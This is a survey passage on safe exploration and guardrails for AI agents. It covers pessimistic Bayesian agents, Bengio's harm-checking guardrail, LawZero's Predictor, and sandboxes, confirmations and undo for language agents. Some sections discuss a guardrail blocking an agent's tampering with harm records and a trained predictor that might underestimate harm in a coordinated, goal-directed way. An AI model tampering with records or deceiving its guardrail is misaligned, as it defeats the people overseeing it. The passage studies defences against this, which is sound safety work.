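With the same 1% limit, agents with the accurate prior entered unsafe squares almost 30 times as often as agents with the vaguer one. Mitta and colleagues explain that when an agent beside an unsafe square tries to move away, it has a 1% chance of slipping into that square. The accurate prior gives this figure, while the vaguer prior gives 1 in 16, or 6.25%.

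Leaving aside the allowance for uncertainty, the accurate prior gives a move to a square beside an unsafe one a two-step risk of about 0.96 × 1%, which is just within the limit. The vaguer prior gives the same move a risk of 0.75 × 6.25%, or about 4.7%, so the agent stays farther away. The agents' recorded movements matched this explanation. Agents with the accurate prior regularly used a square next to a hazard, while those with the vaguer prior took a path one square farther out.

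With the accurate prior, the agent stayed within the risk limit. But the limit covers only two steps, and an agent that keeps accepting risks of nearly 1% will eventually have an accident. The vaguer prior overestimated the danger, which created an unplanned safety margin. A designer can get a similar margin deliberately by lowering the limit. In the last row, with the limit cut to 0.33%, the accurate prior gave almost the same safety as the vaguer one and more successful crossings.

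A vague prior is not a reliable substitute for a strict limit. With the uninformative prior, every action near a hazard seemed too risky, so the agent picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action looked the safest, and the agent repeated it on every visit. One agent kept choosing to stay on a square within sight of a hazard and left only when it slipped. When diagonal moves were added, the vaguer prior's advantage nearly disappeared, with 14.5 unsafe entries against 15.4 for the accurate prior. Agents with the vaguer prior then crossed the bridge only 17.6 times in 500 episodes, compared with 391.7.

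### Ambiguity sets built from a belief

Several methods try to make Bayesian agents less dependent on the exact prior. One is to plan for the worst case in an ambiguity set, which is a set of transition probabilities that the agent derives from its belief. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) does this for an agent that learns from a fixed batch of data. The method aims to give a lower bound on the reward that the chosen policy will earn, so a violation in the paper's tests means that the true reward was below the bound, not necessarily that an accident occurred.

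The first algorithm, BCI, builds a set of transition probabilities for each state and action. Each set contains all the probabilities within a certain distance of their average under the belief. BCI chooses the smallest distance for which, according to the belief, all the true probabilities lie in their sets with probability at least 1 − δ.

This protects the agent against every possible way of valuing the next states, although it needs protection only for the values that its own policy gives them. The second algorithm, RSVF, uses this to build smaller sets:

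1. Guess how valuable each state is.
2. Build the smallest sets that give a valid lower bound for those values.
3. Find the best policy for the worst probabilities in the sets, and calculate the new values.
4. If the sets do not give a valid bound for the new values, add these to the list and repeat.

In a test with a single state and a target of 95% confidence, BCI had no violations and RSVF had 5%, which is the rate the target allows. In two complete MDPs, neither had any violations, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary. A method that used the average probabilities gave no meaningful protection.

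In the single-state tests, Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the algorithms used. The theorems also assume the prior is correct, because the probability 1 − δ is calculated from the belief. Suppose a designer's prior is equivalent to 10,000 imaginary trials with one accident, but the true accident rate is 1%. After 1,000 real trials with 10 accidents, a 95% interval from the belief runs from about 0.05% to 0.17%. The agent then plans for a worst-case accident rate of about 0.17%, roughly a sixth of the true rate.

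A designer can enlarge the set to allow for such errors, but that soon makes the agent too cautious. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) identifies an exact threshold for sets that contain every distribution within a given relative entropy of a nominal model. If p is the smallest positive transition probability in that model, a relative entropy limit of ln(1/p) or more (about 4.6 when p is 1%) lets the worst case put all the probability on the worst next state. The agent then plans as if every action led to the worst outcome the nominal model allows. However, it still ignores any danger to which the model gives zero probability, because the set excludes transitions that would make the relative entropy infinite.

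*Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) addresses the same problem by moving the centre of the set to a prediction designed to stay accurate when the model is wrong, so the set can be smaller. The method performed better than other Bayesian methods in tests on ordering stock and choosing investments, but those are single decisions with no exploration.

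*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) describes a method for sequential decisions that starts with a finite list of threat types, discards types as evidence accumulates, and plans for the worst of those that remain. Its analysis assumes that the list eventually shrinks to the true type, so the guarantee does not cover a threat missing from the list.

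### An adversary who changes the belief

*Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) introduces RAMCP, an algorithm in which a Bayes-adaptive agent still plans for learning but also prepares for errors in its prior. RAMCP treats planning as a game in which an imagined adversary changes the probabilities of the models to make the agent's policy perform as badly as possible, and the agent looks for the policy that does best against this adversary.

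A parameter α between 0 and 1 limits the adversary to multiplying a model's probability by at most 1/α. With α = 1 the prior stays as it is, and as α approaches zero the agent plans for the worst model on the list. With α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the probability of a hazard from 1% to 5%. It can't raise a prior probability of zero, whatever the value of α.

The algorithm simulates possible futures under each model and improves the agent's policy. It then computes the adversary's best response, adds it to a running average of earlier responses, and repeats. Sharma and colleagues prove that one version converges to an optimal policy. A faster version has no such proof but gave similar results.

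One test of RAMCP used a simulated patient who could respond to three treatments in 15 possible ways. The prior gave 25% to one response profile and about 5.4% to each of the others. With α = 1, the agent performed best if the prior was correct, but its performance fell quickly as the true distribution moved away from the prior. With α = 0.2, performance was steadier but lower under the correct prior, and α = 0.6 gave much of the robustness with a small loss of performance. Every simulated patient had one of the 15 profiles, so the test covered wrong probabilities but not a response profile missing from the prior.

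*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) uses a similar kind of search, but its adversary changes the transitions and rewards within fixed budgets. This can account for some hazards that have zero probability under the nominal model. If the designer measures the transition budget by total variation and sets it at 0.01, the adversary can move 1% of the probability to any state in the model, including one that the action cannot reach under the nominal transitions. The planner again becomes cautious, because a 1% chance of disaster at each of 500 steps gives a 99.3% chance of disaster overall.

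### Combining robustness with exploration

Robust agents often avoid unfamiliar actions and so never learn which ones are safe. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019) try to correct this with the uncertainty robust Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation calculates an action's value from its immediate reward and the value of the next state. A robust Bellman equation does this using the worst transition probabilities in a set. The uncertainty robust Bellman equation is a second equation of the same form, which gives an upper bound on how uncertain each robust value is.

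The agent adds a random amount, scaled by this uncertainty, to each robust value and takes the action with the highest total. It therefore tries uncertain actions more often than a purely robust agent. The uncertainty falls as the agent repeats an action, so the extra exploration fades. A version for larger problems estimates the robust values and the uncertainty with a neural network, keeps the ambiguity set fixed, and departs from several of the theory's assumptions.

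In one test, a simulated rover had to cross a grid, and each move towards the goal had a 0.5% chance of ending in failure during training. A purely robust agent, prepared for any failure probability between 0 and 1, never reached the goal. The new agent did well at 0.5%, and its reward fell more slowly than that of non-robust agents as the probability rose. In a pole-balancing task where the pole became longer partway through training, the new agent regained its earlier performance, but the purely robust agent did not.

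These results show a better balance between reward and robustness, but they do not show safe exploration in the sense used here. The new agent still reached the goal in some tests where each move had a 20% chance of failure. At that rate, a rover 15 moves from the goal would fail about 96% of the time. The purely robust agent earned less reward but never failed. Derman and colleagues use "misspecification" to mean a change in the dynamics, and they did not vary the prior.

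### Preparing for the worst prior

In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) remove the need to choose a prior by looking for the policy that does best when an opponent picks the worst prior without seeing the policy. The opponent tries to maximize regret, because if it tried to minimize reward, it could choose environments where no policy earns anything.

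For a finite list of MDPs, an algorithm can find the worst prior by elimination. It tries a prior near the centre of the remaining space, computes the best policy for it, and uses that policy's regret in each MDP to discard priors that cannot be the worst. With high probability, each round removes at least a third of the remaining space. For infinite sets, another algorithm adjusts the policy and the prior together in small steps, but it is not guaranteed to reach the solution.

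In tests with 16 MDPs, the resulting policy had significantly lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. With an infinite set of MDPs, it was the most robust of three policies across six priors. Designers with no information often default to a uniform prior, but these results suggest that it is a poor choice if robustness matters.

But minimizing worst-case regret can require taking a small chance of disaster. Suppose the rover at the slope cannot test the soil. Always going round has a regret of 6 if the slope is firm and zero if it is loose. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret crosses 2.9% of the time, which makes the regret 5.8 in both cases. This policy risks destroying the rover to reduce the worst-case regret from 6 to 5.8.

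The method also depends on the list of environments. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies it to agents that have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and guarantees the best worst-case result over the partners in its training set. A designer who uses these methods doesn't have to specify how likely each environment or partner is, but still has to include the dangerous ones.

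## Pessimism over plausible world models

A designer can avoid listing the dangerous environments by letting the agent consider every environment that a computer program could describe. The environment then doesn't have to be smooth, have finitely many states or allow recovery from mistakes, and what happens next may depend on the entire history. The only remaining assumption is realizability, which means that the true environment must be one of the models. The agent protects itself by planning for the worst of the models it finds plausible.

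### An agent that plans for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define such an agent. It starts with a prior over a countable set of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current probability and keeps the top ones until they hold more than a share β of the belief.
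2. It finds the lowest expected reward that each policy could earn under any of the models it has kept, and picks the policy for which this figure is highest. That figure is called the pessimistic value.
3. It either follows this policy or lets a mentor choose the action.

Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 60%, 25%, 11%, 3% and 1% to five models. With β = 0.95, it plans for the worst of the top three. With β = 0.98, it also includes the fourth.

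Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it relies on the mentor to show it what is worth doing. The agent also has a belief about the mentor's policy, which it updates whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world model and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates the value of that policy in that world. It asks if this value exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin. Values lie between 0 and 1. If the sampled value is 0.7, the pessimistic value is 0.4 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 15%. It also asks whenever the pessimistic value is zero.

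Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor and the chance that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They don't say how long this takes, whereas Plaut and colleagues could give a rate because they assumed local generalization. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent eventually chooses the better one more than half the time.

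### Events that have never happened

The safety theorem covers any event E that a program can recognize from the history, within the computing limits that the designer has set for the world models. E could be the rover tipping over. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E,

the agent never causes E for the first time. If E ever happens, the mentor chose the action that first brought it about. Here w_E is the prior probability of one particular world model, which matches the true environment until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.

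Nobody has to write this doom model down or even think of E. If the class contains every model within the computing limits, including the true one, it also contains a doom model for each such event. The proof has four steps:

1. Until E happens, the doom model and the true model make identical predictions, so the ratio between their probabilities never changes.
2. The probability of the true model rarely falls far below its starting value, for a reason explained below. The same therefore holds for the doom model.
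3. The models that the agent leaves out hold less than 1 − β of the belief between them. If the doom model's probability stays above 1 − β, the agent always plans for it.
4. Any policy that is about to cause E then has a worst case of zero. The agent chooses a policy with a better worst case, or asks the mentor if there is none.

This requires β to be extremely close to 1. If w_E is 10⁻⁹ and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, 1 − β can be at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model's probability is already high when the agent takes over. But the doom model's probability only rises in the same proportion as the true model's. If the prior halves with each bit of description and E takes 100 bits to describe, the doom model's probability can never exceed about 10⁻³⁰ while E has not happened.

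The theorem covers harmless events as well as bad ones. A β high enough to keep the rover from tipping over may also keep it from crossing red sand until the mentor has. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer protects against it, even if a repeat would do more harm.

The agent is also impossible to run in its general form, because it would have to update an unlimited number of models and compare every policy under each of the top ones. Cohen and Hutter call it tractable only when the model class is very simple. They hope better approximations to Bayesian reasoning will make approximate versions practical.

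### Why belief in the truth rarely collapses

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar idea to build a guardrail, or shield, that checks actions proposed by any agent. They call the world models theories, and each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the evidence, where one unknown member is right. The highest probability of harm that any member gives is always at least as high as the correct one, whereas a vote can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority.

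The guardrail therefore needs a list of theories that almost certainly includes the true one. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior, however long the run.

To see why, let W be 1 divided by the current belief in the true theory. Each observation multiplies W by

(probability under the agent's overall belief) / (probability under the true theory).

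The average of this ratio under the true theory is at most 1, because weighting each outcome by its true probability cancels the denominator and leaves a sum of the agent's own probabilities. So W does not grow on average. A positive quantity that does not grow on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. If the probability were higher, an investor could expect to profit from a share priced at W by buying at the start and selling once the price had risen that far.

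The limit is essentially the best possible. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of 5%, a rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the odds of the true theory against its rival fall by a factor of 20, and no later evidence can restore them.

### The list of plausible theories

The guardrail ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Every theory with a probability of α or more therefore makes the list. If

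α < δ × P(truth),

where P(truth) is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always on the list. The true chance of harm is then never higher than the highest estimate on the list, and the guardrail blocks an action if that estimate exceeds a limit C.

The designer has to choose α without knowing which theory is true, and so without knowing that theory's prior. If α is too large, the guarantee no longer applies and nothing alerts the designer, as when L or B is too small.

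Suppose the true theory has a prior of 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, so α must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the leading theory holds half the belief, Bengio and colleagues' counting argument limits the number of other theories on the list to about 14 million, because each one must raise the running total by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α) and the total can only double before it reaches 1. The ranking lowers this limit to about 10 million. If the list accounts for all of the belief, the last theory on it must hold at least α and each theory above it must hold at least as much, but the theories below the leading one have only half of the belief to share.

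A prior of 10⁻⁶ is also generous. If the prior halves with each bit of description, it corresponds to a theory that can be described in about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text. If the theory took 100 bits to describe, the list could contain about 10³¹ theories.

A long list of theories makes the guardrail cautious as well as slow, since one theory that predicts harm is enough to block an action. The list can include theories like Cohen and Hutter's doom models, which predict disaster from actions nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues treat this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce it.

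They also prove a result that needs no list, for observations that are independent and come from the same distribution. As such data accumulates, belief in the true theory approaches 1. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of belief and predicted harm gives a valid upper limit on the true harm. But the theorem does not specify how much data is enough, and the observations of an agent that chooses its own actions do not meet its conditions.

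A broad set of theories has an advantage over methods that rely on a sensor. In the earlier example of hidden tissue damage, SafeOpt used the muscle reading as the definition of safety. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about whether harm occurs and one about whether the system records it. As long as the recording works, both make the same predictions, so evidence cannot rule out one without the other. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the set. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

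### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated bandit with 10 arms. The agent can see which of 10 features each arm has, but a hidden list determines which features are valuable. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the agent initially considers them equally likely.

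The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the average reward of a typical best arm, so the most rewarding arms are the most dangerous. An episode lasts 25 steps unless the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. Each version ran for 10,000 episodes.

With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Reward rose with α at first, but with C = 0.1 it fell again at high α because many episodes ended early. In the middle range, the guardrail performed much like a simpler one that averages the harm estimates over all theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

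With 1,024 equally likely theories, a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires α below about 0.00005. If α is above 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore gives little or no support for the settings that produced a useful reward.

In a separate test with no guardrail or explosions, the highest estimate on the list exceeded the true chance of harm far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a 50% chance of an explosion, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. Less dangerous arms raised the overall figure, much as SafeOpt's average failure rate hid its failures on the worst function.

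Even a guardrail given the true theory had a high death rate with C = 0.1. Taking a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the risk for the whole episode below 5%, C would need to be about 0.002.

### The objection to realizability

The true theory was always among the 1,024 in that experiment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that we cannot expect an agent's models to include the true one in the real world. The world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no set of models that the agent can compute with will include a complete description of the world.

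*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a specific form of this difficulty, called the grain of truth problem. Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. For example, if the class contains all strategies that take less than a second per move, a player who allows for all of them may need more than a second. Then, if both players learn this way, each faces an opponent whom their own assumptions rule out. Researchers have made some progress, but nobody has found a general and natural class that includes a strategy that learns to do well against every member of the class.

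Pessimism offers only limited protection when none of the agent's theories is true. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an agent with only two theories, biased by equal amounts in opposite directions. Suppose the theories put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%, and heads means harm. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.5, so the agent's belief swings back and forth forever. While the guardrail considers both theories, it uses 60%, which is safely above the true 50%. But a surplus of 12 tails is not unusual after 144 tosses, and it puts the odds at about 130 to 1 in favour of the 40% theory. With α = 0.05, the guardrail then excludes the 60% theory and underestimates the risk. A smaller α only delays this. With α = 10⁻⁶, it takes a surplus of about 35 tails, which is typical of runs of around 1,200 tosses.

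### Larger classes and partial theories

A designer can make the class of world models so large that it must contain the true one. Cohen and Hutter consider it harmless to assume that the class contains the true model if it includes every world model that a program can approximate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses causal models written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, and argues that these can express every known scientific model.

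This is a reasonable answer to the question of whether the truth has a positive prior, but it makes the computation harder because the prior on any one theory shrinks as the class grows. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use a prior that falls exponentially with description length, so the list of plausible theories can become far too long to search. An agent that can run in practice has to leave out most of these theories, and the truth may not be among the ones it keeps.

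Another reply is that a theory need not describe everything. To decide whether to cross a slope, a rover needs a theory of soil and wheels but not of the weather on Earth. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest bounds based on partial explanations, similar to those people use when they consider what could go wrong before taking a risk, but leave deriving these bounds as an open problem.

### Sets of probability distributions

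Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, formalizes partial theories. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges an action by its expected outcome under the worst distribution in the set. The world can satisfy such a hypothesis even if no one could write down a complete description of the world.

Aryal and colleagues give an example with two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change every round, and an adversary may be choosing them. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It does so even after the first arm has paid more for a long time, because the hypothesis does not imply that this will continue.

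Realizability still applies, but in a weaker form. One of the agent's hypotheses must make only true claims about the environment, though it can leave parts of the environment undescribed. The standard for success is weaker too. In the robust bandits that Kosoy and Pathak study, regret compares the learner's reward with the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, here 0.4 per round, even if the second arm actually yields 0.8.

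Kosoy had already shown that regret of order √T is possible for a large class of these problems, but not that a computer could achieve it in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak show that a computer can achieve it in polynomial time when the hypotheses are sets of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. They also show that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for them exists unless P = NP.

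Their learner does not explore safely in the sense used here. It is pessimistic about the distributions within a hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. A simpler version, which they describe as a warm-up, deliberately tries actions for which it has no plausible prediction. Otherwise, it picks the action whose guaranteed reward could be highest. It has no safety constraint, so its regret bound has the same weakness as the other bandit results.

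Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In one test, it chose between two arms that gave a reward of 1, one with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. Judging from the regret figures, that chance was about 1% per pull and each run lasted 100 pulls. The agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but planned for the worst case on whether the world was risky.

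| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward. With the wrong prior, Thompson sampling did little better than these agents and had catastrophes in 64.5% of runs.

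In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was almost a hundred times as high as the Bayesian agent's. Its regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The agent avoided the better arm in case it held a trap, so it gained almost no evidence that the arm was safe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

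The experiment is good evidence that worst-case planning protects against a badly wrong probability. But both kinds of world were among the agent's hypotheses, so the experiment did not test the situation that motivates infra-Bayesianism, where no complete model is correct. The implementation also handles only small problems in which actions do not change the state.

### LawZero's safety case

Bengio's proposal has since become a research programme at LawZero, which is developing a system called Scientist AI. LawZero intends to use it as a guardrail that examines the actions of other AI systems and blocks those likely to cause harm. The 2026 paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues sets out the formal safety argument for Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor.

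The Predictor is a neural network trained to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed dataset. Its training data distinguish facts from claims, so an article stating X counts as evidence that someone claimed X. Training never rewards the network for the effects of its predictions. If the Predictor estimates that releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent, the system withholds the answer and can switch to a fallback policy.

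The main theorem addresses a problem that the 2024 paper had left open, which is that a trained network only approximates the Bayesian belief. A network could underestimate harm in a coordinated way, as if it were pursuing a goal. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a network by

C × R.

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks among untrained ones with the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were 10⁻⁹ and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because a dangerous network has to make many matching errors, and that C is small because there is no reason to expect training to favour such networks. These arguments are plausible but informal, and the bound is only as reliable as the estimates of R and C.

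The wider framework still requires a realizable model class, and the theorem measures harm under the Bayesian belief, not in the true environment. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say the theorem does not establish whether that belief accounts for the relevant hazards. They also exclude harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, such as errors a rover makes because its model had no data on loose soil.

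The planned guardrail also differs from the 2024 one by averaging over theories. Suppose a theory with 1% probability predicts that an action is certain to cause disaster, and all the others predict no risk. The average risk is 1%, so a guardrail with a 2% limit would accept the action. A guardrail that used the worst theory on a list including this one would block it. Averaging avoids the search through millions of theories and much of the overcaution. If the prior is right, the accepted risk is 1% on average, but if the prior gives the disastrous theory too little weight, the guardrail has no extra margin to make up for it.

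## What can be built into a language agent's environment

A language agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as tool calls, and sees their results. A tool call is a request to a program outside the model, for example to search a database, run a command or issue a refund. The designer of a Mars rover has to accept the terrain, but a language agent's environment is mostly software, so its designer can often change it to make a safety proof's assumptions true. If the proof needs every action to be reversible, the designer may be able to remove the irreversible ones or build an undo for them.

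Smoothness is the assumption that is hardest to build in. A command that deletes one customer's record and a command that deletes all of them can differ by a few characters, so a safe call certifies nothing about similar-looking calls. Other classical assumptions have closer counterparts:

| Classical assumption | Engineered counterpart | What still has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Safe seed set | Read-only calls, and any action inside a sandbox | The calls change and disclose nothing they shouldn't, and the sandbox has no way out |
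| Known dynamics | Tool contracts and permissions | Tools have no effects beyond their contracts |
| Safe fallback policy | Stopping, or asking a person | Stopping is possible and harmless, and something triggers it in time |
| Reversibility | Transactions, staging and undo | Undo restores everything that matters |

A designer can test some of these conditions before the agent starts, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, but has no such test for a Lipschitz constant.

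### Read-only calls, sandboxes and contracts

An agent that repairs a cloud service can begin by reading logs and listing the running programs. These calls are its safe seed set, and it can learn a lot about the fault from them. But a call that changes nothing can still do harm if it retrieves confidential data, or if a search query contains a secret key. The designer therefore has to limit which data the agent may read and where it may send requests.

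A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where the agent can also try commands that change things. What it learns there is useful only if the sandbox resembles the real system. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark that judges coding agents partly by the state they leave a project in, acknowledges that its sandboxes do not fully reproduce cloud permissions, multi-user systems or long-running services. An agent could delete a shared folder in such a sandbox and see no harm, because nobody else is using it.

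A tool contract specifies what a tool accepts and what it may change. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) uses one in a system that repairs services made up of many small programs. A diagnosis agent can only read. A planning agent proposes repairs built only from seven types of action. A separate program checks the scope and effects of each proposal before anything runs. If it rejects a proposal, it returns the broken rule to the planner, which has up to three attempts. Like a shield in an MDP, the checker does not rely on the agent's judgment.

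Such limits hold whatever the model does. If a refund tool allows at most $50 per call and 10 calls per task, the refunds in one task cannot exceed $500. A refund to the wrong customer can still fall within these limits, so they cap the loss from mistakes without making mistakes less likely. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot study of agents that configure computer networks, found a similar pattern. Higher-level tools made the agents more reliable but did not change the rate of collateral damage. The damage was limited because the network kept its customers isolated from one another. The study was small, with 20 runs per type of interface on one task and as few as four on another.

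### Asking before a change

An agent that asked a person before every call would be safer but not very useful. In *SABER*, a safeguard unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps where asking matters most. They distinguish mutating steps, which change the environment (such as cancelling a booking), from non-mutating steps, which only gather information (such as looking up a booking).

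They analysed runs by three models on simulated airline and retail customer service tasks, comparing each run with a successful reference run. For each run, they counted how many more or fewer mutating steps it had than the reference, and did the same for non-mutating steps. A logistic regression then estimated how much each additional step of difference multiplied the odds of success:

| Model | Tasks | Mutating step | Non-mutating step |
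|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |

Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time. With the figures for Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, one extra or missing mutating step would lower its success rate to about 14%, while one extra or missing non-mutating step would lower it only to 76%.

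Mutating steps made up only 14% to 18% of all steps. SABER therefore asks the user to confirm these steps and lets the agent take the others without asking, so it interrupts the user about once every six turns. A second model decides whether a proposed call is mutating and describes it to the user in plain language. SABER also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and filters old material out of the conversation. With all these measures, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose by 28% in relative terms on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks.

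This is good evidence for asking before making changes, but it measures failed tasks rather than harm. The tasks are largely about changing bookings and orders, so a run with the wrong number of changes is very likely to fail. The regression also only counts steps, so cancelling the wrong booking instead of the right one would not change the count. An agent could also read another customer's file and still complete its task. Simulated users gave the confirmations in the tests, whereas a real person who has approved 30 correct changes may not read the next one carefully. SABER doesn't reuse earlier approvals, so its rate of questions does not fall, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent asks its mentor less and less often.

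### A repair agent with an undo

An agent with a reliable undo can try a change without asking first. The idea predates language agents. In 1983, Haerder and Reuter described the principles of database recovery using transactions, groups of operations that either all take effect or leave no trace. In 2003, Brown and Patterson built an e-mail store with an undo function for its human operators. In 2025, Chang and Geng's SagaLLM brought transaction guarantees to planning by groups of language agents.

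Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use transactions to let an agent explore different repairs for a failing cloud service without human help. STRATUS has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing repairs. The first two can only read. The system measures how bad the failure is with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines.

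The weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. The repair agent works in transactions of at most 20 commands:

1. It records the current state.
2. It runs the commands.
3. It measures severity again. If the service is still running and severity is no higher than before, it keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The safety condition, transactional no-regression, is that severity outside transactions never exceeds its value when STRATUS first detected the failure. It rests on three assumptions:

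- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- The number of commands in a transaction has a fixed limit.

The proof is by induction, as with SafeOpt. The condition is true at the start, and reading does not change the state. A transaction either passes the severity check or returns the system to a state that already met the condition. The induction needs only the first two assumptions. The limit on commands keeps each transaction short and simple.

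Chen, Pan and colleagues give two examples that show what undo adds. In one, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the agent keeps it. In the other, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and undo brings it back to 15. A rule against any step that raises severity would have prevented both the bad repair and the good one. Severity still reaches 30 during the second transaction, however. The guarantee covers only states outside transactions, so it does not protect a customer whose request fails during one.

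To make the undo assumption true, STRATUS allows only commands that it has a way to reverse. It rejects destructive commands or replaces them with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It keeps a stack of changes and reverses them starting with the latest. Cloud platforms such as Kubernetes make this easier because an operator declares the desired state and the platform works to reach it, so undoing a change mostly means declaring the old state again.

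Using the model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab and 9 of 18 in ITBench, two benchmarks that simulate cloud failures. The best competing agents solved 6 of the 13 and 9.2% of the 18. On AIOpsLab, Chen, Pan and colleagues also tested STRATUS without parts of its method:

| Version | Problems solved, out of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Retries, with undo after a failed attempt | 9 | 812 seconds |
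| Retries, without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| A single attempt | 2 | 73 seconds |

Retrying helped much more when each attempt started from a clean state. In many of the earlier experiments, safety measures reduced reward, but here the safety mechanism also improved performance.

The size of the improvement is uncertain with so few problems. STRATUS solved eight ITBench problems by restarting failed components, which worked because the artificial faults did not survive a restart. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix a real hardware fault or misconfiguration. The success rates also do not measure how often undo restores a system exactly. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that covers STRATUS, reports that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

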